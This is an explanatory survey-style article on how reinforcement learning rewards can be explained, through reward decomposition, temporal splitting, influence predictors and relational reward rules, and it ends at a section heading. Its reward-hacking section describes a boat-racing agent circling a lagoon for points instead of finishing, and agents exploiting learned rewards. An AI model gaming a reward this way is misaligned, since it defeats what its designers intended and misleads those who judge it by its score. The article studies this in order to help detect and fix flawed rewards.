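# Reinforcement learning agents that explain their own rewards: methods and limits

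## What a reward is and what it could mean to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives as it acts. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to shape chatbots' answers.

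A reward is a number, and a reward of 7 doesn't show what the agent did to earn it or whether anyone should have wanted that. Designers who write a short reward rule can read it, though they may not foresee what it leads to. In many current systems, a neural network computes the reward instead, so there is no rule to read. A reward explanation is any account, in words, numbers, logic or examples, of what a reward function rewards.

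### Reward, return and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it by four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives a number for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

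Training aims at the total reward over time, the return, and not just at the next reward. Most formulations discount the future. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for only γᵏ of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent expects from that state if it follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Unlike a reward, which the agent gets at a single step, a value is a forecast of everything still to come.

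Suppose a boat in a race comes to a fork. It can go straight and cross the finish line on its third step, which earns 10 points and ends the race. Or it can turn into a lagoon, where it can circle forever and hit a target worth 1 point at every step.

| Choice at the fork | Rewards | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish line | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Lagoon | 1, 1, 1, … | 10 | 5 |

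With γ = 0.9, the finish is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the lagoon is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the best policy never finishes the race. With the same reward function but γ = 0.8, the finish is worth more than the lagoon, and the boat heads for the line.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to get a reward function is to write one. A chess program can get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Outside games, writing one is often harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

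If somebody can already do the task, a program can use inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) takes driving as its example. Drivers balance several things at once, and few could write down exactly how they trade one off against another. The paper assumes that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to the next car, so only the weights have to be found.

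A reward function is appealing partly because it is compact. Ng and Russell called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes when introducing the method. However, behaviour does not determine a single reward function. Ng and Russell describe the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set because it makes all policies equally good. Explaining an inferred reward therefore means explaining one of many candidates.

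People can also recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate or score. Christiano and colleagues used this ability by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with human raters required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. A neural network learned a reward function that fitted the answers, while the agent trained on the network's current predictions.

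The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. If r_A and r_B are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, that the person picks A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if the person picked B. A choice of B therefore strongly pushes A's score down and B's score up. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which lowers the 82% to 79%.

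Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate who will win. Because only the gap matters, scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 82%, and Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the learned rewards before using them. Anyone trying to explain such a reward can interpret a score of 2 only by comparing it with another score.

Developers of language models adapted this recipe. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one score for the whole response. The task usually has a single step and no discounting. With no later rewards to forecast, the value of a response is just its score. Training also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so even a perfect account of the reward model would leave out part of what training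 optimises.

Hand-written rules have returned as verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combines such checks with learned reward models. The reward of a current language model may therefore be part readable rule and part neural network.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The boat at the fork is a simplified version of a real case. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where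 it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The learning itself had worked. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, attributes the circling to the reward for hitting targets, which made it the optimal policy. Agents can exploit learned rewards too, and Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training to prevent this. Such flaws are the main practical reason to want rewards explained. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, argue that a learned reward may not match users' preferences, and that somebody should be able to check it before deployment.

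### Three things an explanation could be about

Someone who asks for an explanation of the boat's reward might be asking what the reward function gives points for. At the fork, the complete answer is 1 point for a target and 10 for the finish. Knowing this isn't enough to predict which way the boat will turn, because that also depends on the discount factor and the map.

Or the person might be asking about value, meaning which future rewards make the lagoon look good. With γ = 0.9, the answer is an endless run of targets, which are together worth 10, while the finish is worth 8.1. Someone could be correctly told that the boat turned left because many more targets lay ahead and still not learn that the finish gives any reward. Research on explainable reinforcement learning has mostly looked at the agent's behaviour. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the policy, a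 particular sequence of steps or a particular action. The reward function has no category of its own, and reward decomposition, which splits a reward into named parts, appears among the methods for explaining actions.

The person might also be asking why this reward deserves to be pursued. The points in CoastRunners were a stand-in for racing well, but studying the point table or the boat's forecasts would not reveal that. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same distinction for decisions in general, where a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, complain that agents trained on human feedback have no real justification to offer beyond "it maximized the reward". Conversely, the race organisers may have excellent reasons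 for wanting fast, clean races without knowing what behaviour their scoring rule rewards.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose learning the reward separately from the policy, which separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. They argue that anyone who understands the reward function then knows what the agent is optimising for. This seems right as a statement about the target of training, but understanding the reward function is not enough to predict behaviour, as the fork shows. The argument also assumes that the trained agent pursues the reward it was trained on. Leike and colleagues themselves treat the alignment of the reward model and the alignment of the policy as separate matters.

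There is still a good argument for starting with the reward. Michaud and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, suggest that objectives may be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. In an example they borrow from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a passenger in a strange city cannot predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will arrive. CoastRunners is a good example too, because its scoring rule is far simpler than the timing of the boat's circles. Michaud and colleagues present the idea as an expectation, not a result, and it is much less certain for a reward model that is itself a large neural network.

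### How to tell whether an explanation is any good

An explanation should be faithful, which means that it names what actually produced the output. Suppose somebody explains the CoastRunners score by saying that the game rewards speed. That would fit a lot of ordinary play, because fast boats often hit more targets. A counterfactual test would replay the same stretch with a slower boat that hits the same targets. If the score stays the same, the explanation is wrong, even if it matched earlier games. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner et al., 2024) describes a similar test of a learned reward function by Michaud and colleagues, who looked for flaws using maps of which parts of an input affect the reward, then altered inputs by hand to check what the maps had suggested.

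A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. A printout of every weight in a neural network is perfectly faithful. The test of use is whether somebody can predict or correct the system with the explanation in hand, and Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four ways to measure this for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

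- People describe in their own words what drives the robot's choices. The score is the overlap between their features and rankings and the true ones.
- People pick the relevant features from a list that includes false ones, and give them weights.
- People choose the best of several possible courses of action, and the score is the share they get right.
- People demonstrate what they think is the best behaviour, and lose marks in proportion to the reward that they leave uncollected.

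Describing and picking features test whether a person knows the rule, while choosing and demonstrating test whether they can use it. Sanneman and Shah warn that people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan. In the fork example, someone who knows both rewards exactly but sends the boat to the finish when γ = 0.9 gets full marks for the rule. If reward is measured by discounted return, they score 1 − (10 − 8.1)/10 = 0.81 for the demonstration.

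An explanation can also be judged by whether it leads to a better reward function, or to better behaviour from the agent that trains on it. People may understand a flaw and still have no better reward to put in its place. Wehner and colleagues also note that readable reward functions, such as decision trees, can perform worse than opaque ones. A fair test needs a baseline, because other methods might fix the same flaw. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept its boat from going in circles, and such feedback requires no explanation. If engineers study a reward explanation for ten hours and the reward improves, the improvement should be measured against what ten more hours of plain comparisons would have achieved.

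## Splitting a reward into named parts

Hand-written rewards are often sums. OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2, for example, trained on the sum of more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the total, so the values it learns are totals too. If an agent in a racing game swerves, its values can show that swerving looked better than driving straight on, but not whether it swerved to get closer to the finish or to avoid a crash. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use both examples in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) to argue that agents should learn about each type of reward separately.

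In reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward function into named parts. At each step the agent receives one number for each part c, and the reward is their sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$$

The agent then learns a separate value for each part. Q_c(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, counting only rewards of type c. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the parts add up to the ordinary value of the action:

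$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so its objective is unchanged. It gets that total by adding the separate values, which is a good reason to trust them as an explanation of the choice.

### Comparing two actions

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B, and its designer has split the reward into four parts. The table shows the rewards the robot has learned to predict for each route.

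| | Delivery | Damage | Noise | Time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A | 9 | −4 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Route B | 8 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| B minus A | −1 | +4 | +1 | −1 | +3 |

These numbers are values, so the −4 is a forecast of all the damage penalties still to come on route A. The robot takes route B because its value of 5 is higher than route A's 2. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the four differences in the bottom row the reward difference explanation, which is usually drawn as a bar chart. Route B is better on damage and noise and slightly worse on delivery and time.

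Four bars are easy to read, but a Dota agent would need more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which has a positive and a negative half. The positive half is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages total 2 and damage alone contributes 4, so the positive half contains only damage, and the robot would prefer route B even if noise did not count.

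The negative half shows why the choice needs every advantage in the positive half. The method drops the smallest advantage from the positive half, adds up the rest, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total is larger than that sum. In the example, nothing remains after dropping damage, so the sum is 0 and any single disadvantage is enough. Delivery and time tie at 1, and the method breaks ties alphabetically, so it picks delivery. The robot's explanation is therefore that route B avoids damage but does worse on delivery, which leaves out the equally large disadvantage in time.

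If route B's advantage on damage were only 1.5, it would no longer outweigh the disadvantages of 2, so the positive half would have to include noise as well, for a total of 2.5. Without noise the sum is 1.5, and only delivery and time together exceed that.

These definitions are still the usual ones. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for communications engineers, presents them as the explanations that go with decomposed rewards. Saulières counts ten works that explain an agent's actions by the rewards the agent expects, mostly through decomposition, and sixteen that explain them by the states the agent expects to reach.

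### Getting the parts right

The value of one part depends on what the agent will do next, which depends on all the parts. HRA, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, instead updated each part as if that part alone would determine the next action.

Imagine the delivery robot one step before its two routes divide, and ignore discounting. HRA gives that position the best delivery value (9, from route A), the best damage and noise values (0 and 0, from route B) and the best time value (−2, from route A). The total is 7, but neither route is worth more than 5. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the best action overall and update every part towards its value for that action:

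$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s', a')$$

With this rule the robot gets route B's own values of 8, 0, 0 and −3. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when a table stores a value for every state and action, the method converges to the best policy and to the correct value of each part.

They also showed what goes wrong without it. In Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, an HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game timed out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. The agent's value for gold was high for every other move, because it was calculated as if the gold part alone would choose all later moves and could still reach the gold. These values explained the agent's choice, since the agent added them up, but they were false forecasts because the agent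 never went for the gold.

A third method, called SARSA, updates its values using the action that the agent takes next in training. Some of those actions are random, because agents need to explore. Designers usually switch exploration off after training, but the values still describe the agent's more erratic behaviour while it was exploring.

### What people learn from the bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Each time, they predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group also saw bars for six types of reward, such as damage to friendly forts. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a value. A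 third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the answers.

Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The bars also had a significant effect when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). So the bars probably helped, but the study did not show that they were enough by themselves.

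Participants' predictions did not improve over the 14 decision points in any group, and at one point everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong. The group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy at three of the points and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The most interesting result is that a few people with no training in AI used the bars to find a real error in what the agent had learned. The agent predicted large penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy, although after training it seemed never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars, though most of those who saw the bars did not mention it. The error arose because the agent sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training, and the values it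 learned with SARSA still included those penalties.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people which of two types of reward an agent prioritized. They ran one study with a highway driving simulator (127 participants after exclusions) and another with Pacman (159). Half the groups saw bars with still images, and half saw short videos without bars. Some groups saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that looks for states where the choice of action matters most, and others saw moments sampled at random from the agent's play.

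The bars improved accuracy in both studies, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman. Overall, combining the two was no better than showing bars for randomly sampled moments, though the combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For example, one driving agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both bars and HIGHLIGHTS judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, against 44% for bars with random moments, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for neither. The uncertainty ranges for the 55% and 44% figures overlap a lot.

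One reason to be careful with these results is that, in Pacman, the researchers determined each agent's true priorities partly from its values, the same numbers that the bars display. Septon and colleagues suspect that the bars suited the task too well. They also trained their agents with HRA, so the bars may have been poor forecasts.

Combining bars with a different kind of video worked better. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, showed people the agent's actual driving alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. In a study with 115 participants, people with both bars and videos got 64% of the comparisons right, compared with 45% for those with only bars, 42% for those with only videos and 31% for those with neither. A second study with 49 people gave similar results, with 63%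 for both, 48% for only bars and 40% for only videos. Bars name a type of reward but don't show the events that produce it, and the videos seem to supply those events. However, participants didn't enjoy the combination, and 53% ranked it last.

None of the groups in the highway studies saw the agents' reward settings. Listing them as "speeding up 8, changing lanes 5, right-hand lane 1" would have answered the questions directly, and anyone who can decompose a reward already has these settings. Bars are more useful when it is hard to predict behaviour from the settings. In Septon and colleagues' version of Pacman, a normal pill earned 1 point and a ghost earned 20 to 160. An agent trained on these rewards still concentrated on normal pills because the maze holds so many of them.

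### Splitting a reward by time

Named parts don't show when a reward will arrive, and timing can determine what the agent chooses, as it did for the boat at the fork. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits values by time instead. Its method, temporal reward decomposition, trains the agent to predict each of its next N rewards separately, plus one number for all later rewards.

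In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, its predictions are:

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both paths are worth 4 points before discounting. The drone flies down because it gets the coins sooner that way, but a reader couldn't tell this from the two totals alone.

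To train such an agent, Towers and colleagues compare each prediction with the matching one from the next state. The reward predicted five steps ahead should equal, after discounting, the reward predicted four steps ahead from the next state. Training on the total alone did not recover the separate predictions. The team retrained existing agents for three Atari games to predict up to 40 rewards ahead, and the agents came close to their original scores while running about 10% fewer steps per second. In Space Invaders, the predictions showed a reward every eight or nine steps. The nearest rewards appeared as sharp peaks, and later ones spread over several steps as their timing became less certain.

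The results with users were poor. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different reward functions. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly. They gave 100 people an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which of the four goals it was pursuing. With a chart and description of the next 40 expected rewards, people were right 34.9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Much of the gain over guessing came from the agent that was trying to die, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged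 about 30%.

A plain video of the agent in a similar situation did much better, at 53%. People also gave the reward charts the lowest ratings for ease and understanding. Even when they were "very confident" in an answer based on the charts, they were right only 35.5% of the time.

The charts didn't name the rewards, though. A dot and a ghost were both worth 1 point, so readers had to guess from the timing which was coming. The study is therefore a fair test of splitting by time, but not of splitting by named parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the two by predicting how much of each named part the agent will collect at each future step.

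### Influence predictors

The agent and its reward function have to be designed for decomposition from the start, as *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by leaving the agent alone and training extra models next to it. Each model, called an influence predictor, watches the agent's training but receives only one type of reward:

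$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s', a')$$

The vertical bars remove the minus sign from penalties, so a predictor for danger gives high numbers near danger. As in HRA, each predictor assumes that the best next action is the one that maximises its own type of reward. Suppose a robot is two steps from a staircase, the penalty for falling is 1 point, and γ is 0.9. The danger predictor gives 0.9 even if the robot always turns away and its expected penalty is 0. An influence is therefore closer to a measure of a reward source's size and nearness than to a forecast of what the agent will collect.

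When a user asks why the agent did not go another way, the system simulates both routes and compares the influences along them. The answer might be that the other route passes close to dangerous blue squares. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested such answers on 81 people, who had to predict whether an agent would go up or down in a grid with coloured shapes. They rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, and counted only the next two. With the new explanations, 85.7% of people got both right, compared with 66.7% of those who saw the average value of each route, 63.2% of those who saw a heat map of values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. Of the three kinds of explanation, only the new one named the dangerous colour, which was the main fact participants needed.

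Because the predictors are separate from the agent, their sum can differ from the agent's own values and lead to a different choice of action. In the grid, the sum gave the agent's choice in 72% of cases, rising to 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the sum of 15 predictors differed from the agent's values by an average of 3.13% over nine test runs. With a decomposed reward, the bars match the agent's values by construction. Influence predictors lack this guarantee because they are designed to work with any agent.

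### Missing parts and wrong weights

Decomposition explains a choice by taking the reward function as given. Because the designer names the parts, the bars usually cannot show that a part is missing, but they can sometimes show that a part has the wrong weight.

Designers usually name the parts. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) splits a robot arm's reward by hand, with one part for an object's shape and one for its colour, and leaves automatic splitting to future work. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the program code of a reward function, splits it into parts and names them. This saves work, but the model can only split what the code already rewards. A neural network that produces a single score has no such code to read, so its designers would have to build the parts in, as some developers do for language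 models with weighted written criteria.

The choice of parts also affects the explanation. Suppose the delivery robot's designer had merged delivery and damage into one part called "parcels", leaving the reward and the robot's behaviour unchanged. Route A would score 9 − 4 = 5 on parcels and route B would score 8, so route B would seem better for parcels, and the chart would no longer show that it does worse on delivery.

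A part that the designer forgot leaves no visible gap, because the bars always add up to the full value. If route B passes a school and nobody included the risk to children, the robot's table doesn't change. A list of named parts makes it easier than a single total would for a reader who already has the school in mind to notice the omission, but that knowledge has to come from outside the reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks people for their preferences to learn about features that a reward leaves underspecified.

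The bars do show how the weighted parts trade off in practice, which designers often don't know in advance. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents on Lunar Lander, a rocket-landing game in which a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. To make learning easier, the game also gives shaping rewards, which are extra points for things like staying upright and approaching the pad. The researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most near the landing pad. Instead, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of shaping rewards for speed and distance, as it did at most other decision points. The agents still landed safely and consistently, so the unexpected result was not evidence of harm.

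A part of the reward can have a tall bar without affecting the agent's choice. If both routes earned the delivery robot 50 points for keeping its battery charged, the battery would have the tallest bar on each route but no effect on which one the robot chose. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures a part's influence by how much the agent's action would change if that part were removed. Removing damage would make route B 1 point worse than route A, so the robot would switch to route A. Removing any one of the other three parts would leave the robot on route B.

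MacGlashan and colleagues, most of whom work at Sony AI, use their tools to find faults during development. In one demonstration, they identify parts of a reward that discourage an agent from exploring, then phase those parts in. This is good evidence that decomposition can help experts repair a design, although it does not show how quickly the same engineers would have found the faults without it. However, a simple version of their algorithm performed clearly worse than ordinary training, and they needed two further changes to match ordinary training across eight test environments.

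An engineer who doubts a weight can also test it with arithmetic. If damage counts w times as much as it does now, the difference between the routes is 4w − 1, so the robot prefers route B whenever w is above one quarter. An engineer who suspects that the damage penalty is twice as large as it should be can set w to one half and see that the robot still prefers route B. The calculation assumes that the robot behaves the same way later on, which may not be true if it is retrained with the new weight.

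Bars would also have made the problem at the boat's fork obvious to anyone who wants the boat to finish, because they would show the targets outweighing the finish. But the bars do not show what to change, because more than one change would work. Raising the finishing bonus from 10 to 13 would send the boat to the finish line, and so would using the lower discount factor with the weights unchanged.

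## Rewards written in terms of objects and relations

A reward component named "delivery" still needs a rule for what counts as a delivery. The rule might be that the parcel is at the customer's door, which involves two objects and a relation between them. A relational representation describes everything this way, using objects and relations instead of a fixed list of features. It can make a reward short enough to read and general enough to cover objects the designer never listed.

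### One rule for any number of blocks

The standard example is the blocks world, where an agent moves blocks one at a time between stacks and the floor. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, describe a state by listing the facts that are true in it. If block c is on b, b is on a, and a is on the floor, the list is:

```
on(c, b), on(b, a), on(a, floor), top(c)
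```

Here "on" and "top" are predicates, meaning properties or relations that are either true or false of particular objects. The fact top(c) means that nothing is on c. Suppose the goal is to get a onto b. As a clause, which is an if-then rule with the conclusion on the left, the reward is:

```
reward(1) ← on(a, b)
```

The agent gets 1 if a is on b and nothing otherwise. This rule stays the same however many other blocks there are, but it only works for a and b. A more general rule uses variables, which are the capital letters below, and a separate fact such as goal_on(a, b) to record the current goal:

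```
reward(1) ← goal_on(X, Y), on(X, Y)
```

X and Y can stand for any two blocks. To ask for c on d instead, the designer changes the goal fact but not the reward rule. Logicians call a language first-order if its statements can contain variables that stand for objects.

A fixed list of features has no variables, so it needs one entry for "a is on b", another for "b is on a", and so on for every ordered pair. With n blocks that makes n(n − 1) entries, or 6 for three blocks, 90 for ten and 110 for eleven. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, each entry needs its own weight, and the existing weights don't help set the weights for a new block. Someone checking the reward for eleven blocks would have to read 110 weights instead of a one-line rule with variables.

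The reward needs fewer clauses than features only if it treats all blocks alike. If every pair of blocks had its own reward value, there would be as many clauses as features.

### Relational reinforcement learning

*Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Dzeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) combines reinforcement learning with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. The agent describes states, actions and values in relational terms. It observes which facts are true, makes a move and receives a reward, without knowing in advance what its moves will do. In the blocks world, the method let the agent abstract from specific goals and reuse earlier learning in more complex situations.

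Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* that, before such an agent starts, designers have usually had to give it background knowledge, observations and limits on which rules to consider, all in symbolic form.

The agent can store its values in a logical regression tree, a series of tests on relations that ends in a number. In the three-block stack above, with a reward of 1 for getting a onto b and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has to move c to the floor, then b to the floor, then a onto b. These moves have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, in that order. A tree could first test whether a move puts a onto b and, if so, give it a value of 1. If not, it could test whether the move clears the last block out of the way and, if so, give it a value of 0.9. Further tests would cover the other moves.

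Puebla and Doumas (2022), in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*, show how a program can grow these trees from experience. They use Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Each action has its own tree, which begins as a single leaf holding one value for all situations. As the agent plays, the program tries out possible questions, such as whether the paddle is to the left of the ball. For each question it calculates how much of the variation in values would remain after a split:

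$$F = \frac{\frac{n_T}{n}\sigma_T^2 + \frac{n_F}{n}\sigma_F^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of all n values at the leaf. The other symbols are the number and variance of the values for which the answer is true (T) and of those for which it is false (F).

Suppose moving right has an average value of 8 when the paddle is to the left of the ball and 2 when it isn't, each case makes up half the visits, and the variance within each case is 1. The overall variance is then 1 + 9 = 10, so F is 0.1 and the question is very informative. A question that made no difference would give an F of about 1. After at least 100,000 visits, the program picks the question with the strongest statistical evidence. If that evidence passes a strict test (p < 0.001), the leaf becomes a question with new leaves below it, and the process repeats at each one.

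To choose an action, the agent follows every tree down to a leaf and takes the action with the highest value. Puebla and Doumas also tried three-way questions, where the paddle can be to the left of the ball, level with it or to the right. These worked more reliably, with eight of ten training runs averaging more than 50 points in Breakout, compared with three of ten for true-or-false questions.

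These trees make values readable, but they don't contain the reward function. In the blocks example, the reward is one line, while the tree needs another value for each extra block in the way. A policy can be more compact. Hazra and De Raedt's system learned two rules for the same task:

```
move(X, Y) ← top(X), on(X, Z), isFloor(Y)
move(X, Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X, Y)
```

Under the first rule, the agent moves the top block of a stack to the floor. Under the second, it puts one goal block on the other once both are clear. The same two rules work for a new goal or for ten blocks. They explain the agent's moves, and a reader could guess the goal from them, but not the whole reward. In Golivand and colleagues' blocks world, for example, the agent receives a small penalty for every move before it reaches the goal, which a reader couldn't learn from either rule.

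Most relational reinforcement learning represents values or policies relationally and takes the reward as given. Hazra and De Raedt explicitly treat the reward as an unknown function. However, Li and Meng (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home*, had a household robot learn a reward function from a person's behaviour, using relational descriptions of how the home changed. *Generalized Inverse Planning* (2020) also learns a utility in "lifted" form, meaning with variables in place of particular objects. *FORM* (2025) adds first-order logic to reward machines, which are automata that give rewards according to what has happened so far.

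### Having a language model write the relations

A language model can write a relational reward from a description of the task. In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a few sentences about an Atari game, along with the types of object in it and their properties, such as position and colour. They left out anything that displayed the score. The model first wrote short functions for relations that might matter, such as whether two objects collide. It then used those relations to write a reward function in Python, and rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on this reward for 10 million frames, with only the screen as input, although the reward itself was computed from the objects.

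In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The model's reward function gives 1 for reaching the top of the screen, a small reward for progress and −1 for touching a car. The functions have names like "has_reached_top" and "detect_collision", so a programmer can follow the code quickly.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared agents trained on this reward with agents trained on the game's real score. A third group trained on reward code that the model wrote without first being asked for relations. The results below are real game scores, averaged over three training runs, with random play for comparison.

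| Game | Real score as reward | Code with relations | Code without relations | Random play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

In Freeway, the agent nearly matched one that trained on the real score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it got about 59% of the comparison score, which Kaufmann and colleagues call competitive. In Skiing, every trained agent did worse than random play, including the one trained on the real score, so that game is a weak test.

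The results for the fourth game, Pong, are hard to interpret. The table gives 16.4 with relations and −15.8 without, but the text describes the two as equivalent and says that neither matched the agent with the real score. A missing minus sign before 16.4 would explain the conflict.

Asking for relations may have improved learning in Freeway and Seaquest, but the evidence is weak. The version without relations also skipped the rescaling step, and it scored 0 in Freeway because a bug kept the code from identifying the player's chicken. The comparison seems to rest on one generated program for each game and method, so a single bug can decide a result. Two similar systems, EUREKA and Text2Reward, have a language model revise its reward code over several rounds, which might catch such errors.

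The bug is also the best evidence that readable rewards are useful, because Kaufmann and colleagues could trace a complete failure to a mistake in the code. This would have been much harder with a neural network that outputs a score. They also claim more broadly that the code is easy to understand, but they support this with examples, not with a test of whether other people understand it.

### Finding the relations behind a success

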